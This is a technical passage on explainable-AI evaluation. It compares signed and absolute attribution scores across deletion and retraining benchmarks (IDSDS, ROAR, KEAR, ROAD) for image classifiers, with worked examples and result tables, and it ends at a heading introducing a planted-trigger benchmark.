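In the absolute sum, pure noise also produces a large positive total. The average absolute value of one pixel's noise is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, so the patch scores about 79.8, with a standard deviation of about 6.0. With a true contribution of $\mu$, the average for one pixel is

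$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/2} + \mu\,\big(1 - 2\Phi(-\mu)\big)$$

where $\Phi(-\mu)$ is the probability that the noise falls below $-\mu$. For $\mu = 0.3$ this is about 0.834, which raises the patch's total by only 3.6, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The increase is small because a positive contribution enlarges some absolute scores and shrinks others. Adding 0.3 to a noise value of 1 gives 1.3, but adding it to −1 gives −0.7, whose absolute value is smaller than before.

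A patch with this contribution would outrank a patch of pure noise about 98 per cent of the time when ranked by the signed sum, and 66 per cent of the time when ranked by the absolute sum. The patch would need about 2,600 pixels for the absolute sum to reach 3 standard deviations.

Now suppose that the true scores in the patch alternate between 2 and −2, with the same noise. The true scores cancel in the signed sum, which is then no different from that of pure noise. The absolute sum rises to about 202, some 20 standard deviations above the noise average. The table gives this distance for both patches and includes the two other ways of removing the sign:

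| Total for the patch | Pure noise: average (standard deviation) | 0.3 in every pixel | 2 and −2 alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | 0 (10) | 3.0 | 0 |
| Positive parts | 39.9 (5.8) | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| Absolute scores | 79.8 (6.0) | 0.6 | 20.2 |
| Squares | 100 (14.1) | 0.6 | 28.3 |

The positive part does almost as well as the signed sum on the weak contribution and still detects the alternating scores. It would fail on a patch whose true scores were all strongly negative, but the absolute scores and the squares would both give that patch a high total.

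The strength of the scores matters as well as their pattern. If they alternated between 0.3 and −0.3, the absolute sum would again be only 0.6 standard deviations above the noise. If every pixel contributed 2, the signed and absolute sums would both be about 20 standard deviations above it. Taking absolute values therefore loses the most signal relative to noise when contributions are weak but consistent in sign.

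These figures also assume that the noise is independent across pixels. If neighbouring pixels share much of their noise, less of it cancels and the signed sum loses part of its advantage. If the noise were identical in all 100 pixels, the standard deviation of the signed sum would be 100, and the contribution of 30 would be only 0.3 standard deviations above zero.

Cancellation in the signed sum is an error for some methods and correct for others. In the earlier contrast detector, with a dark ball on a light background, the plain gradients are −1 and 1. A patch that contains both has a signed sum of 0, although it holds all the evidence for the prediction, and an absolute sum of 2. For IG, the signed scores of the same patch sum to 0.7 with a black, mid-grey or white baseline, which is exactly how much the output falls when the baseline replaces the patch. The absolute IG scores sum to 1.1,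 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, so removing the sign here makes IG's prediction worse for the black and white baselines.

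## Why deletion benchmarks disagree about the sign

Incremental deletion removes features one after another without restoring them, while single deletion restores each feature before removing the next. Hesse and colleagues ran both kinds of benchmark and tested five methods with both absolute and signed scores. Absolute scores did better under incremental deletion for all five methods. Signed scores did better under single deletion, but only for the two strongest of the five.

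### Incremental deletion

The four-feature model $f = 3a - 2b + 0.5c + d$ has an output of 2.5 when every input is 1. Incremental deletion sets the feature with the highest score to 0, records the output, then does the same with the next feature on the list:

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: a, d, c, b | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |
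| Absolute: a, b, d, c | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both orders start with $a$. The absolute order then removes $b$, which was lowering the output, so the output rises by 2. If the benchmark rewards a fast fall, a lower average output is better. The four outputs after removal average −1 for the signed order and 0.375 for the absolute order, so the signed scores do better.

Signed scores perform best on this test for any linear model, provided the scores are correct. The first $k$ features removed in signed order are those with the $k$ largest contributions, and removing any other $k$ features would not leave a lower output. When absolute scores perform better on a real network, the cause must be something the linear example lacks, such as interactions between features or errors in the scores.

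*DeltaTrace* (2026), which attributes a language model's response to the tokens of its input, ranks tokens by signed score for one deletion metric and by the positive part of the score, which sets negative values to zero, for another. The two rankings can differ only among tokens tied at zero in the second, but the order of those ties can affect the result. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compares two maps that differ only by a constant factor, so they should rank the pixels identically. Their deletion results agreed when little of the image was deleted but differed by about 1 per cent at 80 per cent deletion and 2 per cent at 90 per cent, because the software broke ties differently.

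### Single deletion

Single deletion measures the drop in output when one feature is missing and all the others are present:

$$d_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without feature } i)$$

In the example, the drops are 3 for $a$, −2 for $b$, 0.5 for $c$ and 1 for $d$. The drop for $b$ is negative because the output rises without it. The benchmark then compares the ranking by drop with the ranking by score, usually through Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ features without ties, this is

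$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

The signed scores equal the drops, so their correlation is 1. For the absolute scores, the ranks are:

| Feature | Rank by drop | Rank by absolute score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 2 | 2 |
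| c | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| d | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The squared differences sum to 6, which gives $r = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$.

The result reverses if the benchmark uses the size of the drop, $|d_i|$, as its target. The targets are then 3, 2, 0.5 and 1, the same as the absolute scores, so absolute scores get a correlation of 1 and signed scores get 0.4. The model, the deletions and the attribution method are unchanged, but the target now ranks features by how much they affect the output instead of how much they support the class.

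### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues use a signed target. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and replace one patch at a time with zeros. Because they do this after normalisation, which subtracts the average colour, a deleted patch becomes a plain square of that colour. They record the drop in the logit of the image's class and correlate the 16 drops with the sums of the attribution scores in the 16 patches. The average correlation is the in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS:

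$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(S_n, D_n)$$

Here $S_n$ is the list of patch scores for image $n$, $D_n$ is the list of drops, and $N$ is the number of images in ImageNet's evaluation set.

"In-domain" refers to fine-tuning the network on images with missing patches before the test. Ordinary photographs don't have blank squares, so the output of a network trained only on them may fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the missing patch held nothing important. Hesse and colleagues therefore train the network for another 30 epochs (passes through the training data), with one random patch deleted from half of the images. This matches the proportions in the test, which compares the intact image with each of its 16 damaged versions. Because the patches are chosen at random, their positions contain no information about the class. The deletions also don't depend on any attribution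 method, so one fine-tuned network can serve for all of them, whereas a retraining benchmark needs a different network for each.

The main network was ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on intact images from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent. On images missing the patch whose removal hurt accuracy most, accuracy rose from 41.94 to 53.97 per cent. To check that the network still behaved similarly, Hesse and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned versions assigned to the image's class. These differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and another classifier, VGG-16.

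The ranking of methods was also stable. Rankings from different training runs correlated at 0.996 or higher. The ranking with 16 patches correlated at 0.93 with the ranking for 4 patches and at 0.90 with the ranking for 64. Replacing the patches with random values or a blurred image, and fine-tuning to match, gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking, although *Back to the Baseline* found that the choice of replacement can strongly affect rankings in incremental tests.

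### Five methods in both forms

Hesse and colleagues tested signed and absolute versions of five methods: gradient times input (I×G), IG with a baseline of zeros, IG with a baseline of pixel values drawn from a uniform distribution (IG-U), and versions of I×G and IG averaged over noisy inputs, as in SmoothGrad (I×G-SG and IG-SG).

They compared IDSDS with three other benchmarks. The single-deletion score (SDS) is IDSDS without fine-tuning. The incremental-deletion score (IDS) removes the image in 32 steps. FunnyBirds uses computer-generated birds and deletes one body part at a time. Each cell below gives the signed version's score, then the absolute version's. Higher is better in every column.

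| Method | IDSDS | SDS | IDS | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I×G | 0.070 / 0.103 | 0.056 / 0.146 | 0.124 / 0.242 | 0.545 / 0.506 |
| I×G-SG | −0.005 / 0.065 | −0.006 / 0.155 | 0.188 / 0.274 | 0.480 / 0.538 |
| IG | 0.196 / 0.111 | 0.208 / 0.174 | 0.162 / 0.264 | 0.587 / 0.523 |
| IG-U | 0.255 / 0.125 | 0.261 / 0.209 | 0.198 / 0.273 | 0.562 / 0.515 |
| IG-SG | 0.049 / 0.073 | 0.090 / 0.164 | 0.224 / 0.286 | 0.479 / 0.532 |

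The FunnyBirds column has a different scale, on which 0.5 means no correlation. *DECAF* (You, 2026) reproduced the FunnyBirds scores of RISE, a method that masks random parts of an image, on three networks. The scores were 0.558, 0.726 and 0.788, and the underlying rank correlations $r$ were 0.115, 0.452 and 0.576. The score is therefore $(r + 1)/2$, so the gap between two scores is half the gap between their correlations. Signed IG's score of 0.587 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, and absolute IG's 0.523 to about 0.05.

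Removing the sign changes which method ranks first on IDSDS. Signed IG-U scores 0.255, the best result for an ordinary ResNet-50, ahead of Grad-CAM and its variant XGrad-CAM, both at 0.236. Absolute IG-U scores 0.125, which is lower than both of them, Grad-CAM++ (0.213) and Layer-CAM (0.192), and just below Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps (0.127). If the benchmark took absolute values of every map, Grad-CAM would rank first, with its score unchanged because its final ReLU leaves no negative values.

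The top-ranked method also changes on FunnyBirds. Signed IG ranks first with 0.587, but if the five methods had been scored only in absolute form, RISE would have ranked first with 0.576. On the other two benchmarks, Grad-CAM ties with XGrad-CAM for first place whether the five methods are signed or absolute. It scores 0.342 on SDS and 0.537 on IDS, where the best of the five methods reaches 0.286.

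On both IDSDS and SDS, three of the five methods improve when made absolute, so even the single-deletion results don't support a general preference for signed scores. Hesse and colleagues accordingly limit their claim about IDSDS to the better-performing methods. The three methods that improve all have weak signed scores, and signed I×G-SG has practically no correlation with the drops. Removing a sign that carries no information about direction loses nothing, and the size of the scores may still show which patches the network is sensitive to.

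The absolute versions also score much closer together. On IDSDS, the signed versions range from −0.005 to 0.255, while the absolute versions range only from 0.065 to 0.125. Taking absolute values therefore removes most of IG-U's advantage over the weaker methods on this benchmark.

### The effect of fine-tuning

SDS and IDSDS differ only in whether the network has been fine-tuned on images with blank patches. In the five pairs, fine-tuning changes the signed versions' scores only slightly, by between −0.041 and +0.014, but lowers all five absolute versions' scores, by between 0.043 and 0.091. Grad-CAM's score falls by 0.106.

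One plausible reason is that an unfamiliar blank square disturbs the prediction most where the network is most sensitive, whether the covered patch supported or opposed the class. Absolute scores would then correlate with sensitivity. Fine-tuning makes the network more tolerant of the squares, so more of the drop reflects the missing content. Grad-CAM ranks first on SDS and signed IG-U does on IDSDS, so the unfamiliarity of the test images can determine the ranking even when the sign is treated the same way.

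### A replication and the value of a perfect size

You reran IDSDS on ResNet-50 and got 0.194 for signed IG and 0.252 for signed IG-U, close to the published 0.196 and 0.255. This confirms that signed IG-U does well, but the rerun did not include absolute versions, so it does not test whether signed or absolute scores do better.

The same work has a result that bears directly on the sign. You used the true drop for each patch, with its sign removed, as if it were an attribution score. These scores have exactly the right size, so any failure to reach a correlation of 1 comes from the missing signs. You calculated the following averages over the ImageNet evaluation images that each network classified correctly:

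| Score for each patch | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the true drop | 0.378 | 0.673 | 0.062 |
| Signed IG-U | 0.252 | 0.494 | 0.137 |
| Signed IG | 0.194 | 0.400 | 0.125 |

On ResNet-50, scoring patches by the exact size of their effect, without its sign, gives only 0.378. Many patches must therefore raise the logit when deleted, and unsigned scores rank the strongest of these near the top when they belong at the bottom. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the exact sizes are almost useless, and IG-U's imperfect signed scores do better. Much of the penalty for absolute scores on IDSDS may thus come from the benchmark's signed target, however good the maps are.

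On FunnyBirds, the choice between the signed drop and its size as the target explains less of the disagreement. With the benchmark's own part removals, the size of the true drop had a rank correlation with the signed drop of 0.757 on ResNet-50, 1.000 on VGG-16 and 0.983 on ViT-B/16. Removing a bird part apparently almost always lowers the logit, at least on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. Signed IG still beat absolute IG, so its advantage there probably comes partly from how scores add up within a part, where signed noise partly cancels and absolute noise accumulates.

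### Earlier results in favour of absolute scores

Hesse and colleagues contrast their IDSDS result with two earlier papers, both of which used forms of incremental deletion.

Srinivas and Fleuret first tried removing the highest-scoring pixels from ImageNet photographs, but for several methods this changed the output about as much as removing random pixels did. They blamed the sharp edges that black replacement pixels create, so they instead removed the lowest-scoring pixels first and measured the absolute change in output as a fraction of the original output. If a map is good, removing these pixels should change the output little. They concluded that the size of a score seemed to matter more than its sign on this test.

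The design of the test favours that conclusion. In the four-feature example, the signed order now starts with $b$, whose removal moves the output from 2.5 to 4.5, a change of 80 per cent. The absolute order starts with $c$, whose removal changes the output by 20 per cent. Under both orders, the change is 60 per cent after two removals and 20 per cent after three. Absolute scores win because the test rewards removing features that have little effect on the output, and removing a strongly opposing feature has a large effect. This result is compatible with a win for signed scores on IDSDS.

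The other paper, *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), is harder to reconcile with the four-feature example. It tested five integration-based methods, including IG-U, on ResNet-34 and VGG-16, and found that absolute scores did better than signed ones. Its measure compares the output for an image that keeps only its top-scoring pixels with the output for one that keeps only its lowest-scoring pixels. In the example, with two features kept each time, the signed order gives outputs of 4 and −1.5, a difference of 5.5. The absolute order gives 1 and 1.5, a difference of −0.5, so signed scores would have done much better if real networks behaved like the example.

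Yang and colleagues nevertheless objected to absolute scores in that paper, because taking absolute values reorders the features and breaks the connection with properties such as completeness. They proposed a correction that improved all five methods without taking absolute values of the finished scores. The correction keeps a point on the integration path only if its contribution to the feature's score is positive, and then averages the contributions it has kept, so the corrected scores can never be negative. The improvement supports taking the positive part before averaging, but it doesn't show that negative scores are useful.

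### Fixed and updated maps

Incremental deletion normally uses a fixed map, computed once for the intact image. By the later steps, most of that image has been deleted. Hesse and colleagues also tried recomputing the map after every step. The absolute versions did better with fixed maps, as in the earlier papers, but signed I×G, IG and IG-U improved with updated maps and became the best-performing methods.

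Hesse and colleagues suggest that the amount of deleted information explains the reversal. The signs are still right and help the ranking when the test image is close to the one the map describes, but only the sizes remain useful once much of the image is gone. This would also explain why signed IG and IG-U do well on IDSDS, which never removes more than one patch.

The contrast detector from earlier shows how a sign can become wrong while the size stays right. Add two small linear features to it:

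$$f = |p - q| + 0.1u - 0.15v$$

Let the ball's brightness $p$ be 0.2, the background's brightness $q$ be 0.9, and $u$ and $v$ both be 1. The output is 0.65. With a black baseline, IG gives −0.2 to the ball, 0.9 to the background, 0.1 to $u$ and −0.15 to $v$. Every removal order starts by turning the background black. The ball now stands out because it is lighter than the background, so its contribution changes from −0.2 to +0.2.

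| Scores used for the order | Order | Outputs after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, fixed map | q, u, v, p | 0.15, 0.05, 0.20, 0 | 0.10 |
| Absolute, fixed map | q, p, v, u | 0.15, −0.05, 0.10, 0 | 0.05 |
| Signed, updated map | q, p, u, v | 0.15, −0.05, −0.15, 0 | −0.0125 |

The fixed signed map leaves the ball until last because the ball lowered the output in the original picture. The absolute map removes the ball second, which is correct by then, but it also removes $v$ too early. The updated signed map places both correctly. Updating the absolute map would not change its order. Single deletion gives drops of −0.2 for the ball, 0.5 for the background, 0.1 for $u$ and −0.15 for $v$. The rank correlation with these drops is 1 for the signed scores and 0.2 for the absolute ones. This small model therefore reproduces the whole pattern for IG and IG-U, in which signed scores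 do better in single deletion, absolute scores do better in incremental deletion with a fixed map, and signed scores do better again when the map is updated.

The example proves only that the explanation is possible. *Attribution Through the Decoder* lists several reasons why a gradient map may do poorly when a deletion test makes large changes, including interactions between features (as in the contrast detector), saturation (where the output has stopped responding to a feature) and artefacts of the masking. Artefacts alone cannot explain the reversal, since updating the map does not make the damaged images look more natural.

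The results for I×G don't fit the explanation well. If small deletions make the sign useful, signed I×G should beat absolute I×G when only one patch is missing. It does on FunnyBirds, but on photographs it loses on both SDS (0.056 against 0.146) and IDSDS (0.070 against 0.103). A patch is one sixteenth of the image and an incremental step is about one thirty-second if the steps are equal, so both deletions are fairly small. Yet signed I×G is among the best methods with updated maps.

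Updating also turns the benchmark into a search. At each step, signed I×G uses the current slope to estimate which removals will lower the output most, and the benchmark makes those removals and recomputes the scores. Absolute I×G cannot guide such a search because it doesn't indicate whether a removal would raise or lower the output. Yang and colleagues noted in 2023 that input gradients resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change a model's prediction. The search could therefore lower the output partly by exploiting weaknesses of the network, in which case the success of signed I×G would be little evidence of how well its map explains the original image.

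An experiment could test the effect of the distance between the images without a search, by keeping the original map and deleting patches chosen at random. It would delete sets of 1, 2, 4 or 8 patches, each on a network fine-tuned for deletions of that size. If the distance matters, signed IG-U should lose its lead over absolute IG-U as the sets grow.

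## Retraining benchmarks and the information left in negatively scored pixels

IDSDS fine-tunes a network on images with missing patches. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which instead trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images.

### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Make separate versions of the dataset with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels replaced.
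3. For each version, train a new network from random starting weights on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

Low accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method, because it suggests that the removed pixels held most of the information about the class. Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting and compared every method with removing pixels at random.

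Retraining makes a large difference. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so the images still contained most of the information, and the original network had failed mainly because they were unlike those it was trained on.

They also used Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and Food 101, a set of food photographs. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the retrained networks had these accuracies in per cent:

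| Pixels removed | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Highest plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Highest IG | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Highest SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| Highest SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| Highest VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The plain gradient, IG and SmoothGrad did worse than random removal. A retrained network classified the images almost as well from the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest as from the intact photographs. Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad ranked highest took away nearly everything the network could use.

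### How much of the gain comes from removing the sign

SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad only in squaring the gradients before averaging them. To test whether losing the sign explains its gain over SmoothGrad, Hooker and colleagues squared single maps without averaging, which gives the same ranking as absolute scores. After squaring, the gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random removal instead of worse. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the size of a score may matter far more than its direction, but that squaring alone could not explain the large gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

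Smoothness may explain part of the rest. In the example images, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over a wider area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing 90 per cent of a bird photograph at random. Accuracy was 61.95 per cent after they removed scattered pixels, but only 5.33 per cent after they removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither method uses information about the model. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the scattered pixels that remain reveal much of what is missing around them.

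Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps before running ROAR. In 76 of 81 comparisons, the blurred map gave lower accuracy, which is a better result in ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because the filter uses only the map. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper, similarly reports that smoothing the maps of its own method improved their ROAR results, bringing them close to those of Grad-CAM.

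A smooth map can therefore score better on ROAR for reasons unrelated to the sign. A fairer test of the sign's effect would compare signed and unsigned maps with the same degree of blur.

### The Sign issue

Cai and colleagues offer a reason why signed maps do so badly, which they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest signed scores first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image the longest. These pixels may still help to identify the class, and the retrained network can learn from them.

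Removing 90 per cent of the pixels from MNIST images in order of their Integrated Gradients scores left one 7 looking like a 1 and one 9 looking like a 4. The original network may have treated the remaining strokes as evidence for the wrong digit, but a new network trained on such images can learn that this kind of partial 1 means "7".

Their Theorem 1 concerns a feature shared by class $y$ and a rival class, but which is stronger evidence for the rival. Its score is high in images of the rival class and negative in images of class $y$, so ROAR removes it from the former and leaves it in the latter. According to the theorem, the feature then carries more information about class $y$ than before.

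Mutual information measures how much the presence or absence of a feature $S$ reduces the uncertainty about the class:

$$I(S; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid S)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty before checking for the feature, and $H(y \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards. With two equally likely classes, $H(y)$ is 1 bit.

Suppose there are 50 images of class $y$ and 50 of the rival class. The feature is in half of all the images, and 40 per cent of those belong to class $y$:

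| Images that contain the feature | Class y | Rival class | Information about y | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| After removal from the rival class only | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.24 bits | 70% |
| After removal from both classes | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 bits | 50% |

In the second row, the feature identifies 20 images as class $y$ with certainty. The other 80 remain uncertain, with 30 from class $y$ and 50 from the rival class. Their uncertainty is about 0.954 bits each, so the feature provides $1 - 0.8 \times 0.954 \approx 0.24$ bits of information about the class. A classifier using only this feature can do better on these images than on the originals.

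The example assumes that the attribution scores have the right signs in every image, that the benchmark removes the feature from all the rival's images and none of class $y$'s, and that the new network cannot distinguish an image with the feature removed from one that never had it.

Even under these assumptions, the information can fall. If the feature is in all 50 rival images and 20 of the images in class $y$, it starts with 0.40 bits of information about $y$, and removing it from the rival class again leaves 0.24 bits. The proof does not account for this case because it relies on an approximation that is accurate only when a small share of all images lose the feature, and here half of them do.

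More information about one class also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy overall. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a feature appears in 40 per cent of the images in class $y$, 60 per cent of those in one rival class and none in the other eight. Removing the feature from the rival's images raises the information it gives about whether an image belongs to $y$ from 0.05 to 0.15 bits. The information it gives about which of the ten classes is correct falls from 0.27 to 0.15 bits, because it no longer helps to identify the rival. ROAR measures accuracy across all classes, so the theorem shows how negative pixels can remain useful but not how much they raise a ROAR result.

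### Removing by absolute score or keeping the top scores

Cai and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. |ROAR| removes pixels in order of their absolute scores, so strongly negative pixels are also removed early. KEAR (keep and retrain) uses signed scores and removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. It tests whether the highest-scoring pixels are enough to recognise the class, so high accuracy is good.

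Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top pixels and found that this did not distinguish well between the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison with ROAR was uneven because some of the maps were squared. For these maps, ROAR was in effect |ROAR|, which made the differences between methods under ROAR look larger.

With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, KEAR keeps the top tenth of the signed ranking and ROAR the bottom tenth. Cai and colleagues ran both tests on MNIST and on two sets of photographs with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 and STL10. Each cell gives the accuracy for the bottom tenth (ROAR), then for the top tenth (KEAR), averaged over five runs:

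| Dataset | Random tenth | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.62 | 88.93 / 94.38 | 89.30 / 97.34 | 97.02 / 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 74.05 / 72.58 | 84.16 / 83.45 | 79.54 / 83.86 |
| STL10 | 60.19 | 62.16 / 60.42 | 65.85 / 62.71 | 60.66 / 71.99 |

Under ROAR, every method again does worse than random removal. The 97.02 per cent for IG on MNIST fits the Sign issue particularly well, because the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels is almost as useful as the highest-scoring tenth.

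Comparing the two ends of the ranking also shows whether the sign is informative. On CIFAR-10 and STL10, the bottom tenth of pixels is at least as useful as the top tenth for both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, so a positive sign does not identify the more useful pixels. On MNIST, the top tenth is more useful for both methods, which matches what Smilkov and colleagues saw in their maps. For IG, the top tenth does better on all three datasets, by 11 percentage points on STL10.

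### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Full retraining takes a lot of computation, and the new network may rely on different features from the one that the maps explain. Cai and colleagues therefore also tested a faster approach that fine-tunes only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores, and freezes the rest of the original network. KAFT-C (keep and fine-tune the classification head) keeps the pixels with the highest signed scores, and |RAFT-C| removes those with the highest absolute scores. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the epochs, KAFT-C is about 100 times faster than KEAR.

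The next table gives KAFT-C, where higher is better, and then |RAFT-C|, where lower is better, again with 90 per cent of the pixels removed:

| Dataset | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32.87 | 59.15 / 22.07 | 74.22 / 23.05 | 96.47 / 11.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 19.81 / 20.04 | 23.89 / 20.30 | 31.57 / 19.65 |
| STL10 | 15.30 | 19.23 / 13.20 | 19.59 / 14.50 | 36.26 / 13.16 |

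IG ranks first on KAFT-C for all three datasets. Removing pixels by absolute score gives less consistent results. On CIFAR-10, none of the three methods beats random removal at this level.

IG's 11.35 per cent accuracy on MNIST may be weak evidence for the method. It is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the network probably answered "1" every time. Since blank pixels score zero with a black baseline, removing 90 per cent of the pixels by absolute score would erase all the ink, whichever strokes scored highest. A map that copied the brightness of each pixel would do equally well.

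### ImageNet and the Swin Transformer

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used ResNet-50 and Swin Transformer and added three methods: gradient times input, Smoothed IG, and Expected Gradients, which averages IG over many baselines. These are the accuracies with 40 per cent of the pixels removed, with KAFT-C first and |RAFT-C| second:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27 | 51.62 |
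| Plain gradient | 36.37 / 32.74 | 49.65 / 54.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 / 22.64 | 43.77 / 29.82 |
| Gradient times input | 46.20 / 29.21 | 55.90 / 53.51 |
| IG | 51.89 / 25.72 | 57.39 / 54.91 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.13 / 25.17 | 67.75 / 50.36 |
| Smoothed IG | 57.55 / 22.26 | 69.33 / 38.52 |

SmoothGrad has the worst KAFT-C result on both networks, well below random. On |RAFT-C|, it ranks first on Swin Transformer and almost ties for first on ResNet-50. These results would be expected if the size of a SmoothGrad score shows importance but its sign does not, because KAFT-C starts by removing the pixels with the most negative scores, which would then be among the most important.

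The results at 90 per cent removal support this explanation. At that level, KAFT-C has removed the weak scores too and kept only the most positive ones. SmoothGrad's accuracy is now above random on both networks, at 18.08 against 12.98 per cent on ResNet-50 and 27.32 against 8.01 per cent on Swin Transformer.

The comparison is still incomplete, because KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| differ both in how they treat the sign and in the order of removal. Cai and colleagues name an absolute version of KAFT-C but report no results for it. Those results would show how much of SmoothGrad's weakness on KAFT-C comes from the sign alone.

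Even with absolute scores, IG still performs close to random on Swin Transformer. At 40 per cent removal, its |RAFT-C| accuracy is 54.91 per cent, compared with 51.62 per cent for random pixels. In several examples, IG gave high scores to regions with no useful content. Expected Gradients does better than IG in both tests, so IG's reliance on a single baseline may be part of the problem.

### Using IG to judge the benchmark

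Cai and colleagues expected IG to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, because of the methods' theoretical properties. They took it as support for the benchmarks when KEAR and its variants ranked the methods in this order on the three smaller datasets. When IG did badly on Swin Transformer, they looked for a problem with IG.

This reasoning is partly circular, because if IG's success helps to establish that a benchmark is valid, it cannot also be independent evidence that IG is good. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, a 2019 paper, draws the opposite conclusion from a poor ROAR result for IG on CIFAR-10. It argues that satisfying axioms such as completeness does not ensure that a method finds the most important features. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but doesn't guarantee that the top tenth of the pixels will be enough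 to train a classifier.

Comparing the two ends of a signed ranking avoids this circularity because it doesn't require assuming that any method is correct. It still requires assuming that the accuracy comes from the remaining pixels.

### Information in the shape of the removed area

The positions of the missing pixels can reveal the class even if the remaining pixels don't. If a method highlights a bird's outline and the benchmark paints those pixels grey, the retrained network can recognise the bird from the grey outline. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls this class information leakage.

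In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a network was trained on the masks alone, black-and-white images that show only which pixels the benchmark would remove. With masks from IG-SG, the noise-averaged version of IG, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the full images. High accuracy under ROAR may therefore depend little on the surviving pixels, whatever the sign of their scores.

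In the two-class example, suppose the new network can see the grey area where the benchmark removed the feature from the 30 rival images. This area now proves that an image belongs to the rival class, just as the feature proves that it belongs to class $y$. The class of only 50 images remains uncertain, and the information rises to 0.51 bits instead of 0.24. Absolute scores do not eliminate the leak. If the benchmark removes the feature from both classes but leaves a visible mark, the mark carries the same 0.03 bits as the original feature.

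Leakage counts against a method under ROAR but in its favour under KEAR. Rong and colleagues describe a map that makes the benchmark remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network could then classify every image correctly, even though the map explains nothing. IG's high KEAR results may be partly due to this kind of leakage. KAFT-C should be less vulnerable because its frozen layers cannot learn to detect new mask shapes, but the classification head can still use any differences those layers already detect.

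Rong and colleagues made the mask harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They compared IG and IG-SG with two unsigned versions, IG-SQ and IG-Var, which are the IG equivalents of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. With the average colour as the replacement, IG-SG ranked worst of the four when they removed the most important pixels first, and best when they removed the least important first. With the blended replacement, the order from best to worst was IG-SG, IG, IG-SQ, IG-Var in both tests, so reducing the leakage put both signed versions ahead of both unsigned ones. For Guided Backpropagation, however, the squared version was among the best methods when they removed the most important pixels first.

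Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and named the benchmark ROAD (remove and debias). Cai and colleagues object to changing the replacement values, because a benchmark that fills removed pixels with something other than IG's baseline tests a different comparison from the one IG makes.

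Smooth maps also have an advantage in ROAD. When Song and colleagues blurred the maps before running ROAD, the result improved in 78 of 81 comparisons. If squaring made the IG maps smoother, this bias should have helped IG-SQ, so it would not explain why IG-SQ ranked below the signed versions.

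## The BackX comparison of nine methods on a planted trigger

In BackX, Yang and colleagues train a network to react to a pattern they chose, so they know in advance which pixels a good attribution map should rank highest. Retraining benchmarks instead infer which pixels matter from the accuracy of newly trained networks.

### How a planted trigger provides the answer

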